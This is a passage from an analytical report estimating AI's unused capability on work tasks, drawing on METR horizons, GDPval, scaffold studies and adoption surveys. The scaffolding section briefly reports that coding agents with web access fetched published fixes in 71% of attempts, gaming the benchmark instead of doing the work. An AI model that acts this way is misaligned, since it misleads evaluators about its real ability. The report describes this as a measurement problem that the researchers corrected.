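The top rows are extrapolations, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. But the rows show why a 50% horizon overstates what people can delegate. A manager who gave GPT-5 a set of two-hour tasks would get about half of them back wrong and would have to find out which ones. An employer who needs 95% reliability and can't easily check the work can delegate only tasks that are a few minutes long.

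Failures are partly predictable. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate is about half, but a user who has learned which tasks the model reliably completes can delegate those with little risk.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and a result that software can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. An employee who knows the code might finish it much sooner.

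*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* describes a bias in the other direction, which arises because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Suppose ten engineers attempt a task and only two finish, each in four hours. METR would record a four-hour task, although most of the engineers could not do it, and a model that failed would look worse than it should. People also had an eight-hour limit, while the models had none, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, emptysqua.re's review of METR's original paper.

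According to the same review, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that even the new set had few tasks hard enough for the latest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still held, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about three hours.

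### Real assignments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete the work that the company's own researchers give them. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing the code that serves models to users.

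These rates are lower than METR's curve would imply. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would complete about 80% of three-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and OpenAI estimated how long each would take a person. Still, one would expect a shortfall of this size if models do worse outside tidy, self-contained tests.

The 46% covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and they probably kept back many that they expected an agent to fail. It also excludes tasks that an agent finished with some help, which can still save a lot of time. In an earlier OpenAI study, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The newsletter The Rundown AI reported that the study's success charts left out uncertain outcomes. If 20 of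 100 outcomes were uncertain and 40 of the other 80 were successes, such a chart would show 50%, while the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

This use of AI can be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers ran up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. An employer would have little reason to buy that much AI for the office worker in the earlier example, who earns $320 for an eight-hour day, even if the agents could do all of the worker's tasks. But one GPT-5 attempt at a GDPval task cost less than a dollar on average, so the cost depends heavily on how long the agents run and how many run at once.

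### From a 70% win rate to time saved

A model that wins or ties 70% of the time does not cut working time by 70%, because somebody has to read the result and redo the failures. Patwardhan and colleagues measured what this calculation needs. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a graded GDPval task, and experts took 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 itself took about 4.5 minutes. If the professional tries the model once, checks the result and starts again from scratch when it isn't good enough, the expected time is:

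*model time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × human time*

With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, that comes to about 360 minutes, which makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast. With a win rate of 70%, it comes to 235 minutes:

*4.5 + 109 + 0.3 × 404 ≈ 235*

The professional saves 169 minutes, or 42%. The share of time saved equals the win rate minus the share of the human time spent running the model and checking its work, which here is 28%. A model with a win rate below 28% would therefore waste the professional's time, as GPT-4o would have with its win rate of 12.5%.

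Under the same shortcut and with these checking times, a model would need a 78% win rate to meet the 2023 exposure rubric's 50% threshold on average, slightly more than the best expert-graded GDPval score. Many individual tasks would still meet the threshold, because some are much quicker to check than others.

The 42% saving depends on what the professional does after the model fails. If they ran it again and each attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, the saving would rise to 54%. But METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that a model often fails the same task every time. In the extreme case, where the same 30% of tasks always fail, a second attempt only adds checking and lowers the saving to 33%.

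The professional could also accept results that are weaker but still usable. If a model's losses were like GPT-5's, about 29% of them, or roughly 9% of all its results, would be unfit for use. Redoing only those would cut the time by 63%, though some of the work would be of lower quality than before.

| What the professional does with a model that has a 70% win rate | Minutes per task | Time saved |
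|---|---|---|
| Uses everything unchecked | 5 | 99% |
| Checks once, redoes only unfit results | 149 | 63% |
| Checks, tries again once, attempts independent | 184 | 54% |
| Checks once, redoes every loss | 235 | 42% |
| Checks, tries again once, same tasks always fail | 269 | 33% |

Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their method understates the time saved in some ways. A professional would write a better prompt after a failed attempt and get faster at checking with practice. Coworkers often review human work too, and the calculation doesn't count that time. But it also leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes. If a checker missed a serious mistake in one of every hundred tasks, and each took 40 hours to fix, that would add an average of 24 minutes per task and reduce the saving from 42% to 36%. In medicine or law, a single missed error could do far more harm.

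Checking time therefore affects potential almost as much as the model's ability does. Cutting it from 109 minutes to 50 would save as much time as raising the win rate from 70% to about 85%. A firm might make that cut without a better model by asking for sources beside each figure or running automatic tests on code.

### How little of the economy the tests cover

GDPval covers 44 occupations, about 5% of the 831 for which Patwardhan and colleagues had wage data, though they include many of the largest and best paid. The graded tasks cover 208 of the tasks listed in O\*NET, about 1% of the total. Each occupation has five graded tasks, so its score is weak evidence of how well a model would do the rest of that job.

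The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that required talking to people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out back-end software development because it was hard to assess on their platform, although current models are strong at coding. The projects are weighted towards design and media, so a 41.3% pass rate could understate how well models handle office documents and overstate how well they handle work that a client could not hand to a stranger. The pass rate also counts every project equally, although the freelancers' mean price was about three times the median. If a model mostly passed the cheaper projects, the 41.3% it passed could make up a much smaller share of the total value.

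GDPval likewise leaves out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Some of the same obstacles limited savings in Wan and colleagues' simulated interviews. Graded tests thus give better evidence than exposure ratings about what a model can do once it has the files and instructions, but almost none about work that first needs a data connection or a conversation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reach a similar conclusion about both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a digital job from start to finish.

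The tests can also underestimate potential, which here includes speeding up people's work. Fable 5 failed most freelance projects, but a freelancer might have finished some of its attempts much faster than starting from scratch. A test that measures only whether AI can deliver the whole project doesn't count that saved time. Field trials that compare people working with and without AI can measure it.

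Studies can cover more tasks when the tasks are simpler. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET. The researchers found that models mostly improve gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. This makes it more reasonable to extend results from tested text tasks to similar untested ones. It doesn't support extending them to physical work or live conversation, because the researchers chose only tasks a language model could attempt in text.

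## How much more could the same models do with better prompting and tools?

A test score measures a model in a particular setup: a prompt, some tools, a scaffold and a limit on computation. A model that fails a task might have succeeded in a better setup, so its score is a lower bound on what it can do, provided the grading is sound and the model did the work itself. Models don't always do the work themselves. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked coding agents to fix problems in public software projects. In early runs with web access, agents built on DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

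Users or developers can get more from a fixed model in six main ways. They can write better prompts, connect tools such as a search engine, improve the scaffold, generate several answers and pick the best, let the model reason for longer, or fine-tune it (train it a little further on chosen examples).

### Gains measured in training compute

These methods help with different tasks, so their gains are hard to compare. Ten extra points on a maths test may be worth more or less than ten on a general knowledge test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the gains into a common unit. They asked how much more computation a company would have needed to spend on training to get the same improvement:

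*compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C*

Here *C* is the compute that trained the model, and *C′* is the compute that would train a model to the same score without the enhancement. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a small language model, to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat a different model trained with about seven times its compute, which shows only that the gain there was more than seven.

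| Method | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Showing the model a few solved examples | Over 26 on one language benchmark | None | 5 to 50 |
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of test | 0.1% | 1 |
| Scaffold | An agent that plans, keeps a memory and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
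| Selection | A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Longer reasoning | Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Fine-tuning | Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. They took the scores from other people's papers instead of running experiments, and have little confidence in any single figure. The unit also makes narrow gains look broad. A calculator can make a small model as good at arithmetic as a much larger one, but it won't improve the model's translations, while extra training compute usually helps with both.

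These figures are for models from 2023 and earlier. Released chatbots now search the web and reason before they answer, so users already have much of what the table lists. Researchers have to test current models with different prompts and tools to find out how much capability is still unused.

### Two scores for one model

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, according to results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The test consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by making moves, and the score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people.

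According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the benchmark's standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the setup dropped the oldest parts of that too. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long history instead of losing the start of it. Neither change gave the model any information about the games. On the public games, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 13.3% to 38.3% while producing a sixth as much output.

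ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published a fuller comparison for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each reasoning setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
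| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Going from low to maximum reasoning added 45 points in the standard setup but less than one in the adapted setup, because the model was already close to a perfect score there. We therefore can't simply add up the gains from different methods. The adapted setup was also cheaper at every reasoning setting, so higher scores don't always cost more.

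Comparing scores from the two setups can also make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a widely shared comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Only Sol's score came from the standard setup, in which Astra scored 62.7%.

Little of this gain counts as unused capability, because OpenAI had already turned on both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, before it tried them on the games. The low scores understated what those products could already do, and only developers who had built their own software without the settings were missing the gain. The games also differ greatly from paid work. ARC Prize points out that they have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most problems outside a test. EconoTimes noted in an October 2026 article on the model's two results that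 OpenAI reported no score on GDPval, which would have shown how well the model did on office tasks.

### Coding agents

Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds that programmers use: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. They also repeated runs without changing anything, which most earlier comparisons had not done. The table shows results for four of the models on the 45 hardest tasks, each of which would take a developer at least an hour. The ranges cover all three scaffolds and any repeat runs.

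| Model | Tasks passed out of 45 | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 to 38 | $0.39 to $0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20 to 27 | 0.31 to 0.41 yuan |
| HY4-Preview | 21 to 26 | 1.63 to 4.13 yuan |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 to 22 | 0.52 to 2.09 yuan |

No scaffold was best overall. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks at the median, the same as rerunning one scaffold, while switching models changed 26%. Costs sometimes differed much more than outcomes. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but Claude Code did not do detectably better. With Claude Opus 5, a version of Claude Code from a year earlier did about as well as the current one.

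Other comparisons mostly agree. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, and the model 2.7%. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points in pass rates but up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task. If a firm already has a decent coding agent, changing its scaffold would probably do more to lower its costs than to increase the number of tasks it completes.

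Scaffolds matter more when something gets in the model's way. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to a context window (the text it can take in at once) of about 20,000 tokens. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 with a scaffold that shortened old tool output and intervened when the agent got stuck. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue when a long response was cut off. The standard ARC-AGI-3 setup has a similar flaw. These cases show that a bad setup can hide a lot of ability, but they don't show that improving a good setup would help as much.

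### Written procedures

For office work, the best evidence concerns what the model knows about the job. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts or templates, that an agent can open when it needs them. It gave 87 tasks to 18 combinations of model and scaffold, with and without skills that people had put together for that kind of task.

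Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The rate rose from 40.5% to 53.0% on office tasks and from 19.1% to 33.3% on finance and economics. All 18 combinations improved, but average results got worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the instructions prescribed a more complicated method than the task needed. Short instructions helped far more than exhaustive ones, which added less than a percentage point.

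The average gain is probably larger than most users would see, because Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks where skills made no measurable difference. The test therefore leaves out some of the work that a written procedure doesn't help with.

Giving an agent written instructions adds little to the cost of running it. Xu and Wu (2026) found in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* that the instructions are a small part of the text an agent processes, and that providers mostly charge a reduced rate for them because the same text is repeated. In *SkillJuror* (2026), reorganising the same instructions so that agents read the details only when needed helped on 23 tasks, hurt on 15 and made no difference on 44, at slightly higher cost.

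Using a written procedure mainly requires someone's time to write it, and asking the model to write it instead may not work. When agents in SkillsBench wrote their own instructions before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no instructions. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) had more success with procedures drawn from a stronger model's completed work, which an outside check had confirmed. Three weaker models gained 4.5 to 18.8 points with these procedures, but they were repeating the same tasks, and most of the gain came on tasks the stronger model had solved. This approach would suit a firm that processes the same kind of claim every day better than one whose projects are all different.

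### What a higher score is worth

A gain in score can save more or less time than its size suggests. In the GDPval example earlier, the share of time saved was the model's success rate minus 28% for the time spent running it and checking its work. If the same deduction applied to SkillsBench's office tasks, a written procedure would double the time saved, from 12.5% to 25%. On a task that takes a person 404 minutes, that is about 50 minutes more. If a specialist spent eight hours writing the procedure, it would have to be used ten times to save that much time. In finance, using the model would take the professional more time than it saved without the procedure, and save about 5% with it.

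Repeated attempts can instead raise a test score a lot while saving a professional little time. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of doing the same 404-minute task well enough, and each attempt is independent. With up to five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 83%. But if the professional has to check each attempt until one is good enough, the time saved rises only from 2% to 5%. If software could reliably pick out a good attempt, so that the professional checked only one, the saving would be about 50%. Programmers can often use automatic tests for this, but a lawyer choosing between five drafts of a contract usually has no equivalent.

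A setup may also suit the test better than any real job. Liu and Han cite an earlier comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, got Claude Opus 5 to 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with their own scaffold, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. This is strong evidence that the model can solve such games, but an insurer that wanted a similar gain in handling claims would need someone to build a scaffold for claims, and might not have an automatic score to show whether it worked.

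Some of these gains shrink as models improve. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding a planning step made weaker models more accurate but only made stronger ones cheaper to run. The gains from written procedures may last longer, because even a better model won't have a firm's approval rules unless someone provides them. In SkillsBench, GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models tested, gained 16 to 20 points from written procedures, about as much as the average model.

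A model that does very well in its best setup can still be hard to use. Mowshowitz found that most user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, despite its high scores. The main complaint was that it could solve very hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. A test with a precisely stated task won't detect that weakness, and a better scaffold can fix it only by getting the missing information from the user.

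### Counting the same gain twice

Many exposure ratings already account for better tools, as the 2023 rubric does for the tasks it gives half weight. Scaling up an exposure estimate by the gain from better tools can therefore count some of that gain twice.

Multiplying an estimate of exposed work by a measured gain from better prompting or tools can count some of the same gain twice. Suppose a firm has 1,000 hours of work. Raters judge that a chatbot alone could halve the time for 150 of those hours, and that added software would make this possible for another 350. Counting the second group at half weight gives 325 hours of exposed work. An analyst then reads that written procedures raised pass rates by about half, from 33.9% to 50.5%, and multiplies 325 by 1.49 to get 484. But 175 of the 325 hours were included only because the raters assumed somebody would build extra software. Counting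 the second group in full would give 500 hours, so the multiplication nearly cancels the discount for that software. Starting from 500 would give 745 hours, including 245 for which the raters thought such software could not halve the time.

The same mistake can happen with newer ratings and graded tests. The 2026 ratings by Mouchel and colleagues already assume an agent that can browse the web and use office software. Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% on freelance projects came from an agent working in a scaffold, so adding a further allowance for agents would count the scaffold twice.

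To avoid this, a researcher can fix the setup first and then estimate every task with it. An elicitation gain then adds to potential only if the original estimate did not assume it. For the office worker with the 40-hour week, the 7.5 hours that AI could save already include 2.5 hours from the link to company data. If a good written procedure let the model save a third of the time spent on analysis instead of a quarter, potential would rise to about 8.3 hours.

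## How much of this capability is already in use?

To estimate unused capability, researchers have to subtract the work people already use AI for from the work AI could do. They have four kinds of evidence about current use: surveys of firms, surveys of workers, AI companies' usage logs, and traces that people leave when they build AI into their work. Headline figures for the United States in the second half of 2026 range from about a quarter to more than half, but they measure different things, and none is a share of working time.

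### Asking firms

The main official figure comes from a Census survey sent to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Between 21 September and 4 October 2026, 24.6% of firms used AI, up from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page where the consultancy Kent Applied tracks the Census data.

These figures depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks, which meant more than simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The question now covers "any of its business functions". In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) calculated that manufacturers' reported use was 7.5 percentage points higher under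 the new wording, more than double the old rate. Since 19 October 2026, the question has referred to "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) wondered whether the new term would affect the results.

Only about 10% of firms responded during a recent three-month period when the survey included extra questions on AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). That still produced about 117,000 responses, but firms that answer may differ from those that don't. Among firms that responded in late 2025, about one in ten didn't know whether they used AI.

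Other sources give much higher figures. In the New York Fed's 2026 regional survey, 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers used AI, even without counting firms that used it only to search for information (Liberty Street Economics, 2026).

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That is twice the share that reported using AI in the Census data, even though firms that pay for AI normally use it. Either the firms in the payment data are unusual, or many Census respondents overlook or don't count subscriptions that their colleagues use.

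### From 18% to 78%

Allen compared three surveys from late 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which goes to executives, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce. In a survey of workers, 41% used generative AI for their jobs.

These figures could all be right, because they have different units. For example, a town might have 100 firms, 99 with 10 employees each and one with 1,010. Suppose the large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI, and half the staff at those 18 firms use it for two hours of a 40-hour week. Then 18% of firms use AI, 59% of workers are at a firm that uses it, about 30% of workers use it themselves, and they use it for about 1.5% of all hours worked in the town.

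| What one counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18 of 100 | 18% |
| Workers at firms that use AI | 1,180 of 2,000 | 59% |
| Workers who use AI themselves | 590 of 2,000 | 29.5% |
| Working hours spent using AI | 1,180 of 80,000 | 1.5% |

In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI. In Willison's averages of Census data up to early October 2026, 40.7% of these large firms used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees.

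Allen thinks differences in samples and units are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. But weighting by employment explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* applied that weighting to the Census survey for the same winter, and the share rose from 18% to 32%.

Reported AI use in the executives' survey is still high without weighting, at 69.4%. In that survey, 27% of respondents are at firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 2% in the Census survey. But if firms of each size used AI at the rates in Willison's averages, a sample with that mix would show only about 30%. Executives therefore report AI use far more often than Census respondents at firms of similar size.

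The questions probably explain some of this difference. Executives choose from seven categories of technology, including robotics, image processing and data processing with machine learning, which may remind them of systems they would not think of if asked about "AI". Counting only language models lowers the weighted figure from 78% to 54%. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use, while Census respondents may assume the question is about substantial use. He treats the 78% as an upper bound on the share of workers who have access to AI tools through their jobs, which is very different from how much they use them.

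### Asking workers

Surveys of workers avoid the problem of one person answering for a whole firm. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks roughly 5,000 adults under 65 each quarter, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 adults and counted workers as AI users if they used AI for work at least once a month.

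| What counts as use | Share of US workers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 53% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| At least monthly | 45% | Summer 2026 | Lazer and colleagues |
| A "yes" to using generative AI for the job | 45% | May 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| A few times a week or more | 32% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Daily | 16% | August 2026 | Gallup |

The surveys agree fairly well if you allow for how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Gallup's share of users is more than three times as high under its loosest definition as under its strictest.

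### How much each user does

Even a daily user may use AI for only a small share of their working time. In the Real-Time Population Survey, people who used generative AI for work in the previous week report whether they used it on one, several or all workdays. They also choose a range for the time they spent actively using it on those days, according to the notes to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. Somebody who picks "every workday" and "15 minutes to 1 hour" uses AI for between 1.25 and 5 hours a week, or 3% to 12.5% of a 40-hour week. The ranges are too wide to measure one person's use precisely, but they are more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

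The share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 31% in November 2024 to 45% in May 2026, but the average user's weekly hours stayed flat. Total use therefore grew mainly because more people started using AI. Established users could still have increased their hours if most newcomers use it lightly and so lower the average. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks, on average, than newer users in similar jobs. Some of that difference may be because keener people started earlier.

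Executives use AI lightly too. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. While 69% of firms used AI and more than two-thirds of executives used it regularly, executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. If 45% of workers used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, they would be using it for 1.7% of all working time. If they each used it for five hours, the share would be 5.6%.

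An adoption rate can greatly overstate how much of AI's potential people are using. This is also true of adoption rates for firms, because a firm where one employee writes advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. In the Census data, 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

The benefits are also concentrated. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and that this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Very few workers would therefore have savings close to the average across all workers.

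Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed each worker the ten most important activities listed for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those generative AI regularly helped with. More than 40% of activities had adoption rates above 20%, but under 3% had rates above 50%. The activity with the highest rate was reading documents to gather technical information, and about 61% of the people who did it used AI for it.

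The activity a person was doing explained only about 11% of the variation in whether they used AI for it. Also accounting for differences between individuals raised this to 44%, though age, sex, race and education added little. Two people doing the same work can therefore differ greatly in how much AI they use, and an occupation's average doesn't show this.

### Reading the logs

Usage logs record what people did with a model, so they do not rely on anyone's memory. The best-known analysis of how people use AI for work is the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses a language model to match each conversation in a sample of Claude conversations to the O\*NET task it fits best. Anthropic publishes figures for tasks with at least 15 conversations or 5 different accounts.

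Wan and colleagues report that 17.2% of O\*NET tasks reached that threshold in the January 2026 release. The share rises to about half when counting O\*NET's broader "detailed work activities" instead and treating an activity as covered if any of its tasks is. Neither figure measures the share of work, because a task with 15 conversations counts as much as one with 50,000, and a task below the threshold may still have some users.

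Coverage also depends on how thoroughly researchers search. Wan and colleagues searched 4.5 million public chatbot conversations and found at least 50 suitable examples for 143 of the 2,087 activities. They estimated that a broader and deeper search of the same conversations would have found enough for 806.

The number of conversations is a poor guide to how many people use AI for a task. Bick and colleagues break it into three parts:

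*conversations = amount of the task people do × share done with AI × conversations each time*

Suppose 1,000 office workers each write a report, and 20% of them use AI for one conversation each. That makes 200 conversations. Another 100 programmers each fix a bug, and half of them use AI for 20 conversations each, which makes 1,000. A log of these conversations would show five times as much programming as report writing, although four times as many people used AI for reports.

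This is one way logs can overrepresent coding. Another is that a provider's customers may not resemble the workforce. Modifying software was one of the two most common activities in the Claude data, along with tutoring students.

The classifier also usually has no information about the user's job, so it can identify a request to edit a document but not whether the request came from an editor, a lawyer or a scientist. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from Claude (March 2025), ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 across tasks.

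Business traffic is also hard to count. Companies that build Claude into their own software connect to it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic has reported on this traffic separately from chatbot conversations. Separating them makes sense because a system that processes invoices overnight could send 10,000 requests without any worker opening a chatbot. Counting those requests as ordinary conversations would make it look as if thousands of people use Claude to process invoices, but leaving them out would miss work that AI does.

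### Agents that people have set up

Logs don't easily show whether someone is trying AI once or relies on it. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) looked for evidence of a firmer commitment to using AI in "skills", the written procedures for agents described earlier. Many people publish their skills on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Writing a skill takes some effort, so someone who writes one probably wants an agent to do the task repeatedly.

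Lee and colleagues started with 3.8 million skill files and cut them to about 888,000. They dropped duplicates, files they couldn't retrieve, and files that had no instructions, had only very short descriptions, weren't in English or had nothing to do with work. Software then scored how similar in meaning each file's description was to each of nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks. A task's score is its average similarity to all the files, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by their importance. Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041.

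The ranking of occupations matched estimates of what AI can do better than Claude usage. Its correlation was 0.56 with ratings of how feasible it is to train AI on a job's tasks, 0.47 with the 2023 exposure ratings and 0.26 with Claude usage. Lee and colleagues suggest that people build agents only where the technology works reliably, whereas trying a chatbot takes almost no effort. They also found that scores rose with pay across most jobs but fell with pay among jobs that require at least a master's degree. The work in those jobs may be harder to write down as a procedure, or the professionals who do it may prefer not to write it down.

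The scores do not measure rates of use. A task can score well because its description resembles a typical skill file, even if nobody has written a skill for it. Industrial production managers rank seventh, just above database administrators. It seems more likely that their task descriptions share words about planning and monitoring with many skill files than that these managers build more agents than most other workers. Shared wording could also explain part of the match between the scores and capability ratings, which come from the same task descriptions.

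The ranking held up when Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with about 53,000 skills from a separate marketplace. But both collections probably overrepresent technically skilled early adopters, and they leave out procedures that firms keep private. Publishing a skill also doesn't mean that anyone runs it. The study helps show where people are trying to hand over routine work, but it doesn't estimate how many hours of AI's potential are already in use.

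### Use that goes unrecorded

Managers don't always know what their staff do with AI. Gallup's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 52% of US employees used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, but only 47% said their organisation had integrated AI tools. So at least 5% of employees used AI without saying that their organisation had integrated it. The share is probably higher, because some people at organisations with AI tools don't use them. One in five employees didn't know whether their organisation had integrated AI.

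The Census data show the same pattern. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Some of this use may break company rules, and some employers may have no policy. If an employee pastes sales figures into a chatbot through a personal account, the provider's log may include the conversation but not the employer's name, and the employer may tell the Census Bureau that it doesn't use AI. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, because so many executives now report using AI.

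Workers can also use AI without realising it, such as when an email program suggests the next sentence. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. Logs from one provider also miss some of this use, because Claude's records, for example, don't cover a feature that runs on a Google model.

Agents also make hours of use harder to interpret. A worker who spends five minutes instructing an agent that then works alone for three hours would report five minutes of active use. As more people delegate work this way, subtracting reported hours of use from potential will increasingly overstate how much capability is unused.

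## How large is the gap when potential and use are compared directly?

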